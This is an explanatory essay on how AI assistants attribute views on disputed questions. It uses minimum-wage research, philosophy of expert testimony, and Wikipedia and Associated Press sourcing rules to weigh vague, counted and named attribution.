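# Should AI assistants say whose views they are reporting on disputed questions?

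## The ways an assistant can say who holds a view

When asked a disputed question, one on which informed people disagree, AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often report views instead of giving a verdict. They write that "some experts argue" one thing and "critics say" another. The words that tell a reader who holds a view are its attribution. "Some experts" is vague attribution, because no reader could work out who those experts are. An assistant could instead use named attribution, which names a person, organisation or document, or counted attribution, which gives the share of a defined group that holds the view.

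### Facts, forecasts and values

Take the minimum wage, the lowest hourly pay that the law allows. People who argue about it are often arguing about different things.

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that two years later fast-food employment was about 3.5% lower than it would have been without the law. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, uses the same two data series and finds an effect near zero. Dube measures the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1% that the policy adds to average pay. A conventional comparison gives −0.19, and a comparison group reweighted to match California's earlier path gives −0.04. Pay rose by about 7%, so these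 elasticities imply job losses of roughly 1.3% and 0.3%. Much of the disagreement is over how many jobs California would have had without the law, which no dataset records.

Other disputes are about forecasts. The United States has never had a $15 federal minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic estimates for Congress, projected that one would eliminate 1.4 million jobs, a figure reprinted in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage* (2021). In *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online calculator for increases of up to $17, CBO calls the size of such effects very uncertain, partly because it cannot know how fast wages will grow anyway. The faster they grow, the less effect a new minimum would have. CBO's job forecast can be tested only if Congress passes the increase.

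People also disagree about values. CBO expects a higher federal minimum to raise the earnings of most low-wage workers and to put some others out of work. Two people can accept every number in that estimate and still disagree about whether the raises are worth the lost jobs. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Milton Friedman held that both sides wanted a living wage for all and differed mainly in their predictions. But when Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading research universities for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), they found that the specialists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their numerical estimates. (Friedman was writing about disinterested citizens, so this finding doesn't clearly refute him.) A reader who learns that most economists in some survey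 oppose a wage increase therefore still doesn't know what those economists expect to happen to jobs.

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and an assistant that wrote "some experts believe the rate is $7.25" would suggest doubt where there is none. But a settled question can become disputed. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, a January 1987 newspaper editorial calling for a minimum wage of $0 claimed a "virtual consensus among economists". Economists now disagree about the minimum wage, and even about whether the research on it is divided. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected summaries of the American research from published papers and found that most gave the impression of an even split. They then gathered the estimates that best captured each study's conclusions, in most cases by asking the researchers themselves, and found that 79.3%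 of these estimates pointed to job losses. An assistant that writes "economists are divided" therefore takes a side in that dispute, and the reader probably won't notice.

### One answer in six wordings

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The assistant can answer in its own voice:

> Raising the minimum wage costs some low-wage jobs, but usually not many.

This is a claim about jobs, and the assistant is wrong if the claim is wrong. The reader isn't told that anyone disputes it or where to start checking it. That would be fine for an undisputed fact such as the $7.25 rate, but economists disagree about this claim, and some would object to "some" and others to "not many".

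With vague attribution the answer becomes:

> Some economists argue that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, while others say it has little or no effect.

This is now a claim about economists, and it is true if a handful can be found on each side, whatever happens to jobs, so the assistant has committed itself to almost nothing. The reader learns that economists disagree but not whether the camps are equal in size, who is in them or what evidence they rely on. Such phrases are weasel words, which suggest authority without saying whose, and many style guides restrict them. Official bodies use them too. CBO writes that many studies have found little or no effect on employment and "many others" have found substantial reductions, though it also refers readers to longer reports that set out its method.

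A reader who sees only "experts warn" has no reason to ask who paid for the survey behind the warning. For example, the news story *AOC-backed $30 minimum wage plan could backfire in unexpected ways, experts warn* (Macias, 2026) drew on a survey from the Employment Policies Institute. According to OCPA, an Oklahoma policy group, the institute commissioned a survey of 166 economists that spring. Neumark and Shirley list the institute among organisations opposed to higher minimum wages. Neither the institute's sponsorship nor its position makes the economists' answers false.

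The assistant might describe the group:

> Economists who study local labour markets find little or no job loss from higher minimum wages.

This sounds more informative, since the reader learns what kind of evidence the group works with and could search for it. It also gives the assistant more room for error, because the description has to fit. Godoy and Reich (2019), in *Minimum Wage Effects in Low Wage Areas*, compared counties and other small areas and detected no adverse effect on employment. But David Neumark of the University of California, Irvine, has also studied local labour markets, and a list of his work from the Hoover Institution (2026) includes "Accounting for City Size, Minimum Wages Reduce Jobs Almost Everywhere". So the sentence is false. "Economists who compare counties on either side of a state border" would be safer. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences,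 Same Old Answer*, trace the case for that method to papers of 2010 and 2011, so a description that narrow identifies the group almost as well as a name would.

Counted attribution needs a poll or a tally:

> In a 2021 poll of leading US economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, 45% agreed that a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states, 14% disagreed, and 33% were uncertain.

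The reader can now see how opinion is distributed, including the large share who took no side. The assistant has to report the group, the date, the statement and the figures correctly, and it can get any of them wrong. The percentages above are those given in *Biden and Krugman Are Misleading the Public about Minimum Wage* (Harsanyi, 2021), which puts the panel at over 80 economists. The Kent Clark Center lists 43, three of whom did not answer. FEE's *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021) reports the same result as "76 percent" by leaving out everyone who had not taken a side, which is correct arithmetic but gives a very different impression.

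The exact wording of the statement matters just as much. In 2015 the Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether a $15 minimum would make employment "substantially lower", and only 26% agreed. Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." An assistant that left out "substantially" could report either poll's result as the share of economists who think minimum wages reduce employment.

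A named body gives the reader an institution to look up:

> The Congressional Budget Office expects that a higher federal minimum wage would leave some low-wage workers jobless, but it considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

When an assistant attributes an estimate to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the reader can find out what CBO is, how it made the estimate and whether it has since revised it. The assistant is also claiming that the view is the institution's own, which is easy to get wrong because many institutions publish research they do not endorse. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), for example, distributes both of the California papers described above, the one with the 3.5% loss and the one with a loss near zero. Writing "the NBER found" would misattribute either result, because NBER working papers carry a notice that the views are the writers' own.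 Ambiguous abbreviations are a smaller problem. "EPI" can mean the Employment Policies Institute or the Economic Policy Institute, whose website hosts a 2019 letter from economists in support of a $15 minimum wage.

Finally, the assistant can name people and link to their work:

> David Neumark concludes that most credible evidence shows job losses among low-skilled workers. Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer, who reviewed 72 published studies, conclude that the losses are typically small. (Each sentence ends with a link to the work.)

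This commits the assistant to the most, because the people must exist, they must hold these views now, and the links must lead to places where they express them. The reader can check all of it, and may notice that the two conclusions are compatible, which "some say, others say" conceals. Most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small. Neumark's point is mainly about the direction of the effect. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, focus on its size, and object that earlier reviews show at best whether the effect is negative, not whether it is large. Their median own-wage elasticity is −0.13, so a policy that raised restaurant workers' average pay by 10% would remove about 1.3% of restaurant jobs.

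The dispute remains. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reanalysed two prominent studies that had found little or no job loss, one of them co-written by Dube and Zipperer, and called the null results "fragile". They argue, for instance, that one study divided employment by a population figure that itself falls when minimum wages rise, which can hide lost jobs. Readers can follow the argument in this much detail if the assistant names the economists, but not if it only says "some economists".

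### Why a citation is not an attribution

A citation is a link or reference that an assistant gives to support a statement. Citations and attributions often appear together and are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant writes "Raising the minimum wage eliminates few jobs" and puts a numbered link to Dube and Zipperer's paper at the end. The sentence is still in the assistant's own voice, and a reader who doesn't open the link can't tell that two particular economists reached this conclusion, or that others contest it.

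An assistant can also attribute a view without citing a source. A reader of "David Neumark thinks minimum wages reduce employment" knows whose view it is but has to search for where he set it out.

An attribution can still be vague when it comes with a link. In a 2021 column, which Harsanyi quotes, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that "only a minority of economists" expected a $15 minimum wage to cause large job losses, and linked to the Chicago polls. Harsanyi followed the links and found that in the 2015 poll, 26% agreed that employment would be "substantially lower", 24% disagreed and 38% were unsure. He calls Krugman's claim misleading, which seems half right. The 26% were a minority, as Krugman wrote, but so were the 24% who disagreed. Readers had to click the link to find this out, which Krugman could have avoided by putting the three percentages in his sentence.

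### Answering from memory and answering with retrieval

How likely an assistant is to get a name wrong depends partly on where it gets the name. An assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict which words come next. Training leaves the model with statistical associations but no library of documents to consult. When it answers from memory, it produces a name as it does any other word, by predicting what fits the preceding text. That will probably work for Neumark and the minimum wage, since the two appear together so often. For a less prominent economist, the model may produce someone else's name because it fits just as well.

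Memory also goes out of date. Clemens and colleagues first released their California paper in July 2025 under another title, and later added two-year estimates. Dube and Zipperer's collection held 88 studies in its first version and 97 in *Minimum Wage Own-Wage Elasticity Repository* (2025). An assistant trained before such changes can credit the right people with a superseded result.

With retrieval, the assistant first runs a search, usually on the web. The system copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, so the model can take a name straight from a page and link to it. This makes invented names less likely, but the search may still bring up a poor page, or the model may credit one person named on the page with a claim made by another.

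The Clark Center poll shows how an assistant can end up using a worse source in place of a better one. The Center shows its percentages as charts, so a tool that keeps only a page's text may return the economists' comments without the totals. The assistant would then have to get the totals from someone else's account. Harsanyi reports that 45% agreed and 14% disagreed. FEE's headline figure is 76% agreement among those who took a side. The Cato Institute gives 50% and 16%, possibly because the Center also publishes a version weighted by each expert's confidence. An assistant could attribute any of these figures to the Clark Center.

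## Why knowing who holds a view helps a reader judge it

A passer-by who hears a stranger state a difficult piece of mathematics has more reason to believe it if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than if the stranger turns out to be nine years old. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives this example in *Experts* (2001), an influential essay on how laypeople can choose between experts who contradict each other.

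Some philosophers hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts disagree, because nobody can believe both. Laypeople don't know enough to settle the matter, so they have to judge the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert (including degrees and other credentials), each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's track record.

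### What "some experts" takes away

Credentials, interests and track records belong to particular people or organisations, so a reader of "some economists argue" can't look them up.

Credentials are probably the least serious loss, because an assistant can restore much of this evidence by describing the group as, say, "labour economists at research universities". Credentials also prove less than they seem to. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the expert's belief about it is. A professor of labour economics who has never looked at the California data is an expert on wages but may have no authority on what happened to fast-food jobs there. If the assistant names the professor, the reader can check whether they have worked on that question.

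An expert's interests matter more. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap could have a cause other than bias, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of their most promising drugs. Either way, a reader should want to know who paid for a study with a favourable conclusion, and the phrase "researchers found" doesn't help them find out. Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a layperson to discover, but the layperson needs to know who the expert is. Names are much less useful against a bias that a whole field shares, which worries Goldman more because outsiders can hardly see it.

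Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can use them even if they don't know the right answers when an expert speaks, because many claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. But people can only recognize that record if they know the same astronomer made all the predictions, which they can't learn from "experts predict an eclipse."

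Checking economists' forecasts works less well for the minimum wage. Two years after California raised fast-food pay, economists still disagreed about whether the raise had eliminated many jobs, so a layperson who had kept a list of their forecasts couldn't have told which were right.

A named expert also has something to lose by being wrong. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, questions whether an expert's judgement is evidence for a claim at all, but quotes a more favourable account by Jean Goodwin, who studies argumentation. Goodwin compares an appeal to an expert partly to a bond, which gives citizens "some means to assess the expert and some reason to trust" what the expert says. Part of the reason is presumably that the expert's reputation will suffer if the claim turns out to be wrong, which doesn't happen when the claim is attributed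 only to "some experts".

Readers given only vague attribution can still see the arguments, if the assistant reports them. Laypeople often can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the rival leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert knows more. Readers can only compare experts this way if they know who is speaking, because the "critics" who raise an objection in one sentence may not be the "critics" who fail to answer one in the next.

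### How much a second expert adds

Vague attribution also gives readers a rough idea of how many experts agree. "Several economists think so" sounds like stronger evidence than one economist's opinion, and it often is, but how much stronger depends on how those economists came to agree.

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, its odds are 1 to 1. An expert who gets such questions right three times out of four is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true (75%) as if it is false (25%), so learning that the expert believes it triples the odds to 3 to 1. Learning that a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently triples them again to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

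Suppose the second expert is instead a follower who believes whatever the first one believes, like the guru's slavish disciples in Goldman's example. The second person's multiplier is the chance that they agree with the first expert when the claim is true, divided by the chance that they agree when the first expert has wrongly accepted a false claim. A follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, even with a thousand followers. Followers are right exactly as often as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence. Someone who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time also adds none, if the rate is 80% whether the guru is right or wrong.

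A small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if most of the larger group are following someone else's judgment. Say five economists accept a claim and two reject it. If all seven judged independently, and each is right three times out of four, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of the claim. But if four of the five follow the fifth, while the two dissenters did their own work, the odds are 3 to 1 against it. If an assistant reports only that "several economists" accept the claim, or gives only the count, the reader can't tell which case applies.

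Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that followers add nothing, and offers a qualified defence of judging a view by how many people hold it. Alves and Posselt explain one of his reasons in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate. People who follow a weather forecaster may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, and their choice of whom to follow is then evidence in the forecaster's favour. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly distinguishes people who parrot an expert from people who rely on one while checking that the expert is reliable and watching for contrary evidence.

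Zach Barnett gives what looks like the right answer to this in *Belief Dependence*. Whether agreement adds evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. If a student blindly copies a classmate's exam answers, the two are certain to match, so the copy is no evidence that the answers are correct. If the student checks the answers while copying and corrects half of the mistakes, a match is no longer certain, so it gives the observer some evidence. Similarly, if a colleague of the expert above accepts all the expert's correct claims and catches half of the false ones, the colleague's agreement doubles the odds that a claim is correct.

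| Who believes the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| An expert and a blind follower | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| An expert and a colleague who catches half of the expert's mistakes | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Experts can depend on each other in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who all tell the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. If they all judge a chicken to be male, the probability that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had looked. Economists' methods vary more, but economists who share a dataset or a way of choosing comparison areas will tend to share its errors.

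Sometimes several publications share an author. Arindrajit Dube wrote one of the two California papers, co-wrote the review of 72 studies, and co-wrote one of the studies that David Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reanalysed. An assistant could truthfully write that "several publications find small job losses or none", and the reader would not know that one economist worked on all three. The same could happen with Neumark's publications on the other side.

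Names can also show that an agreement is stronger evidence than usual. Barnett shows that if two reliable people rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent people. *Value of independence between experts* makes the related point that groups which draw on a wider set of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a hypothesis in error. This may apply to economists who have spent years looking for faults in each other's work. If Neumark and Dube both concluded that a minimum wage increase had eliminated many jobs, a reader who knew their history should give their agreement more weight than that of two strangers, but couldn't do so if told only that "two economists agree."

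### The case for leaving names out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, has argued that once people know the reasons for a claim, it should matter little who holds it. The argument comes from probability theory, and a smoke alarm illustrates it. Fire makes smoke, and smoke sets off the alarm. For someone in another room the alarm is good evidence of a fire, but someone who is already looking at the smoke learns nothing more from the noise. Experts are like the alarm. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. Someone who has only the expert's opinion can infer that good arguments probably exist. Someone who has the arguments doesn't need to infer it, so that

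P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's opinion) = P(claim is true, given the argument).

People who know only that an expert holds a view still want to hear the reasons. Once they fully know the reasons, the expert's name tells them little more. The technical term for this is that the argument "screens off" the expert.

Naming who holds a view can also lead readers into the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. A reader who learns that the Employment Policies Institute commissioned a survey of economists may dismiss their answers without asking what the questions were. An assistant that gave only arguments would prevent this, but it would also withhold evidence the reader may need. A sponsor's interests are relevant to how far to trust someone's word, even though they don't affect whether a fully stated argument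 is valid.

Yudkowsky says the argument applies only if the listener can understand the technical case, and that even then a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the case leaves out. An AI assistant's answer will often fall short on both counts. It may give each side two sentences, and a reader can't assess the argument from a two-sentence summary of 72 studies, so they still have to rely partly on who holds the view.

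### When the reasons are enough

Readers can judge some steps of an argument without knowing who made them, such as Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's objection to dividing employment by population. If a town with 1,000 people and 100 restaurant jobs loses 50 people and 5 of those jobs after the minimum wage rises, it still has one job for every ten people, so a study that used this ratio would find no effect. Anyone can follow this, and the point would be just as good coming from a restaurant owner. But a reader can't tell from the example whether people left the places in the study, or whether the minimum wage was the reason, and has to rely on someone else for that. Goldman calls statements that a layperson can't check "esoteric", and expects them to make up a large part of most experts' arguments.

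Readers who can't judge an argument may be better off ignoring how persuasive it sounds. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* explains in terms of probability that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1, leaving them unchanged, while the expert's opinion in the earlier example multiplies them by 3. For a reader who can't judge the arguments, one reliable person's opinion could be worth more than a page of anonymous arguments.

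*Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) goes further and concludes that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject. That rule isn't enough on a disputed question, because the reader still has to decide which expert to defer to. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts. This is a serious problem for Goldman's approach, and Goldman's own verdict on the layperson's prospects is "decidedly mixed". Someone who looks up Neumark and Dube will find two economists with long lists of publications, and may be no closer to choosing between them. Even so, their names give the reader more to go on than "some economists" would.

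The case for leaving names out is strongest on questions of value. Economists have no special record of being right about whether higher pay for most low-wage workers justifies some lost jobs, and no later event will show who was right. Readers can weigh the reasons for themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting someone's moral judgement differs from trusting them about facts. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024) calls those who think it does "pessimists" and those who reject this "optimists". If the pessimists are right, a name should usually count for less on a moral question than on a factual one. Even an optimist needs some way to recognise good moral judges, and a record of correct predictions won't identify them. Still, some people want to follow a particular authority on moral questions. A Catholic who asks about the death penalty may want to know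 what the Pope teaches, not just that some religious leaders oppose it.

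## What newsrooms and Wikipedia require

Newsrooms and Wikipedia have written rules on when a writer may report a view without naming anyone who holds it. Reporters at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, interview people who may need protection. Wikipedia's volunteer contributors use only published material, so most of the people they report on have already put their names to their views. An AI assistant answering a question about the minimum wage is much more like a Wikipedia contributor.

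### Wikipedia's case against "experts declare"

"Weasel words" first appeared in print in 1900, in Stewart Chaplin's short story "Stained Glass Political Platform". Chaplin described them as words that suck the life out of their neighbours, as a weasel sucks an egg and leaves the shell. Theodore Roosevelt, who traced the expression to a private conversation in 1879, used it in a 1916 speech in St. Louis and apparently brought it into public use. This older sense covers any word that empties another of meaning, while Wikipedia's editors are mostly concerned with vague attribution.

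Wikipedia's Manual of Style lists "unsupported attributions" that editors should watch for, including "some people say", "experts declare", "science says" and "it is widely thought". It gives a reason close to Goldman's. These phrases seem to support a statement, but they can leave readers unable to assess where the view came from, and they may disguise a bias. An editor who finds one can rewrite the sentence or add a tag such as "by whom?" to warn readers until someone fixes it.

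In 2009 Viola Ganter and Michael Strube used these tags to study weasel words. They sorted most of the examples into three groups: vague quantities ("some people", "experts"), passive verbs that leave out the speaker ("it is said") and adverbs that weaken a claim ("probably"). A ban on particular phrases is therefore easy to get around. An assistant told never to write "some experts say" could switch to "it is often argued", which tells the reader even less.

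Wikipedia doesn't ban the phrases, and it allows two main exceptions. An editor may use one in the opening of an article, or in the first sentence of a paragraph, if the text that follows gives the attribution. For example:

> Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. David Neumark concludes that most credible evidence shows losses among low-skilled workers. Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer conclude that the losses are typically small.

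The first sentence would be vague attribution if the answer stopped there. Here it tells the reader what the next two sentences are about.

The other exception covers a reliable source that makes the general statement itself. If a review article states that most labour economists accept something, a Wikipedia editor may repeat "most labour economists" and cite the review, as long as the phrase represents the source accurately. An editor who reads ten papers and finds that seven agree may not write "most economists", because Wikipedia forbids its contributors to publish conclusions of their own. A claim that most scholars hold a view needs a source that states this directly, and a claim about what most people think needs at least one published survey.

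This second exception can let a misleading summary through. Most of the published summaries that Neumark and Shirley collected gave the impression of an even split, but Neumark and Shirley's tally of the estimates contradicted it. A Wikipedia editor could have taken "the research is divided" from any of those summaries without breaking a rule. Still, the reader would have had a document to check and a named author responsible for the word "divided".

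### Putting the name in the sentence

Wikipedia's citation guideline, *Citing sources*, asks editors to use "in-text attribution", which means naming the source in the sentence as well as adding a footnote, for some kinds of statement. Editors should always do this for biased statements of opinion, and may need to do it for quotations, close paraphrases and summaries of someone's position. One of the guideline's examples is the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people can reach fair decisions only if they reason as though behind a "veil of ignorance". Without Rawls's name, the sentence would seem to present his theory as Wikipedia's own view, even with a footnote to his book.

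An editor can sometimes avoid having to attribute an opinion by replacing it with a fact. "John Doe is the best baseball player" needs the names of people who think so, but the editor could instead write that Doe led the major leagues in batting average for four seasons running, which people can agree on even if they disagree about who was best. This works less well for the minimum wage. A writer could replace "many people think California's fast-food law backfired" with a figure for lost jobs, but economists dispute the figure too, so the writer would still have to say whose estimate it is.

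The choice of verb can favour one side even when an assistant names both. Wikipedia's Manual of Style recommends plain verbs such as "said" and "wrote", because "found" and "pointed out" can imply that a person is right, while "claimed" can imply doubt. If an assistant writes that Dube "found" that job losses are small, while Neumark "claims" that most studies show losses, it names both economists but implicitly sides with Dube. Wikipedia's caution about "found" may be excessive when an economist has calculated something, but the assistant should still use the same verb for both economists.

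Wikipedia's citation guideline also includes the rule "say where you read it". An editor who knows Smith's argument only from Jones's book should cite Smith as "cited in" Jones, but needn't credit the search engine that led to Jones. Following this rule would help with the Clark Center's minimum wage poll, which Harsanyi, the Cato Institute and FEE report differently. An assistant that took its figure from FEE could write "according to FEE's account of the Clark Center poll, 76% agreed". Writing only "according to the Clark Center" would hide that the figure was secondhand.

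### When a name makes a fact look like an opinion

Attribution can also mislead when a fact is undisputed. Wikipedia's citation guideline gives the example of crediting *The New York Times* with the news that the sun will set in the west this evening, which suggests that the newspaper alone has discovered it. The guideline says editors should normally state simple, agreed facts without naming anyone in the sentence, though they can still add a footnote. AP similarly tells its reporters to state obvious or well-known information as fact and not credit it to an anonymous source.

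Attributing two opposing views by name can mislead readers more than attributing one. In a hypothetical example from Wikipedia's guideline, a sentence sets Charles Darwin's account of human evolution beside the view of one John Smith, who thinks people came here "in pods from Mars". The sentence attributes both views accurately but gives them equal standing. The guideline's suggested correction is to state in Wikipedia's own voice that humans evolved through natural selection, and to credit Darwin with explaining it first.

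Wikipedia's editors are supposed to prevent this kind of false balance by giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, not its support among editors or the general public. The rule covers the number of words, the amount of detail, the order of the material and the pictures. The BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, adopted a similar position on science reporting in 2011. It warned that setting an opposing view against a scientific consensus could make an issue seem more controversial than it is, and it wanted programmes that included such a view to make clear how credible that view was.

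Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, proposed a rough test in 2003 of how much support a view has. If a majority holds it, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority holds it, it generally doesn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

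This seems a good test for the phrase "critics say". A writer who can't find one prominent critic should wonder whether there are enough critics to mention. But finding one doesn't show that there are enough, because a tiny minority can have a well-known member. David Irving, who denied the Holocaust, is easy to name, but that isn't evidence that many historians agree with him.

The harder problem is deciding what is settled. Wikipedia requires reliable sources to agree, so the question mostly becomes which sources are reliable. The 1987 editorial mentioned earlier claimed a "virtual consensus among economists" on the minimum wage. A careful encyclopedia editor that year might have stated as fact, with a footnote, that minimum wages destroy jobs, but a few years later would have needed to name who held that view.

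### What AP requires of its reporters

The Associated Press' basic rule, given in *Telling the Story*, is that reporters should attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute. They should give a source's full name and enough information to show why the person is credible, such as a job title, employer, age or home town. If a quotation comes from a report or an email, they should mention that too.

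The Associated Press requires a source for any information that its own journalists didn't witness, gather or confirm. Its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the attribution should be in the same sentence as the information, just before or after it. A list of sources at the end of a story wouldn't be enough.

Not all journalists want this much attribution. Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, set out a range of positions on sourcing. One was that reporters must attribute to a named source everything they don't know from eyewitness experience or established knowledge. Another was that too much attribution clutters a story, so reporters should verify the facts and reveal every source to the editor, but give readers only the names they need.

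The Associated Press accepts unnamed sources only for "information and not opinion or speculation" (*AP News Values and Principles*, 2024). The information must be vital to the report and unavailable any other way, and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. A news manager must learn who the source is and approve the material before it goes to the editing desk. AP routinely seeks more than one source when the sources are anonymous, but sometimes accepts a single authoritative person who provides very detailed information.

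When AP doesn't name a source, the story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, what motive the source had for talking. It must also describe the source as closely as possible, so AP allows "a senior official in the British Foreign Office" but not "a source". Editors can't change the description without consulting the reporter, since a small change could make it false. Changing "a senior official" to "senior officials", for example, would make one person's account look like the agreement of several.

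Other guidance for journalists is similar:

- The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises reporters to ask a source for documents, because a reporter who has the documents can cite them and may not need the source at all. It also suggests writing that a source "insisted" on anonymity, to show readers that the reporter didn't grant it lightly.
- RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, written for broadcasters, tells journalists who repeat another outlet's anonymously sourced story to credit that outlet and describe its sources as clearly as they can.
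- NPR, the American public radio network, doesn't let unnamed sources give opinions about other people.

The ban on anonymous opinion matters most for disputed questions, because so much of what people report about them is opinion. AP's version seems to have been unusually strict. An unnamed person who forwarded an AP memo to Poynter's *Romenesko Memos*, a media news column, called the policy tougher than those of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Under AP's rule, a labour economist couldn't anonymously tell a reporter that a $20 minimum wage was a mistake, but might be able to reveal anonymously that a government department had suppressed a study of it.

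AP also bans something very close to "some experts say". Its journalists may not cite unnamed "diplomats" or "analysts" for facts or views that are widespread and easy to get elsewhere. If many analysts hold a view, at least one of them will probably say it on the record. Wide agreement in a field, a common excuse for vague attribution, is therefore a reason to name someone. A reporter who leaves out the name saves some effort but leaves the reader less informed.

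### Why newsrooms want names

The usual reasons for naming a source are that readers can judge the source and that the source has to answer for what they say. David Boeyink gave both reasons in a 1990 article that Toronto Metropolitan University's *Anonymity and believability* quotes. He wrote that an unnamed source "speaks without accountability" and that readers lose the chance to judge for themselves, however confident the reporter and editor are. The Digital Resource Center's *Authoritative/Informed, and Named Sources*, which teaches people to evaluate news, calls readers' inability to judge the source the chief problem with anonymous sources.

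AP adds that names build trust, and mentions a poll in which only 17% of Americans considered the news media very accurate. The poll shows a lack of trust, but not that unnamed sources caused it. AP goes too far when it writes that a report full of verifiable facts from named, authoritative sources is "impossible to dispute". Neumark and Dube are named, authoritative sources whose papers are full of figures that other economists can check, yet they have disputed each other's work for years. Naming sources makes a dispute easier to follow but doesn't end it.

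Newsroom advice on reporting how many people hold a view is less developed. The Journalist's Resource tells reporters not to assume how many scientists share a conclusion, and to give the level of agreement in numbers when they can, because "consensus" has no fixed threshold. Myers, whom the site quotes, would use the word for agreement among 99% of scientists, a supermajority or a simple majority. "There is a consensus among economists" could therefore describe a group in which almost half disagree. The site acknowledges that reporters won't find a number for every topic, though scholars tend to track agreement on controversial ones.

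### The case for "widely regarded"

*Pop Goes the Weasel* (2010) is an essay by a Wikipedia contributor who spent years trying, without success, to soften the guideline on weasel words. It mainly argues that a statement about general opinion can be a plain fact. For example, *War and Peace* is widely regarded as Tolstoy's greatest novel. Nobody who knows the subject disputes that this is the general opinion, and reporting it is not evasive. Such wording may even be needed for neutrality. The essay argues that "Gary Snyder is a beat poet" is an opinion, while "many people regard Gary Snyder as a beat poet" is a fact.

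Requiring editors to replace "widely regarded" with one critic's name would make a general opinion look like that critic's personal taste, which is the same mistake as crediting the sunset to *The New York Times*. Wikipedia's neutrality rules are consistent with the essay on this point. They allow editors to describe an opinion as widespread where that is justified, and recommend that the article on Shakespeare mention how widely scholars and the public consider him one of the greatest authors in English.

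The essay also objects that the guideline targets wording rather than claims. Editors who know nothing about a subject can search for suspicious phrases and demand sources for them, while the same claim goes unchallenged if it is worded differently. For example, "Many people regard 'beatnik' as a pejorative term" gets a warning but "The term 'beatnik' has some pejorative connotations" doesn't, although the essay treats the two as equivalent. This is a fair complaint, and it also applies to judging an assistant's answers by counting phrases, since an assistant could score perfectly by stating every disputed claim in its own voice.

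On disputed questions, the undecided often have no representative, because people who are unsure seldom write papers saying so. They made up about a third of the panel in the 2021 Clark Center poll. An assistant that named Neumark for one side and Dube for the other would leave them out, whereas the vague sentence "many economists are unsure" would at least mention them.

A writer can still cite a source that describes the group. For the undecided economists, that source is the poll. For Tolstoy, it might be an encyclopedia or a literary history whose author reports the general opinion. The writer can then keep "widely regarded" without pretending that one critic speaks for all, and the reader can check the source.

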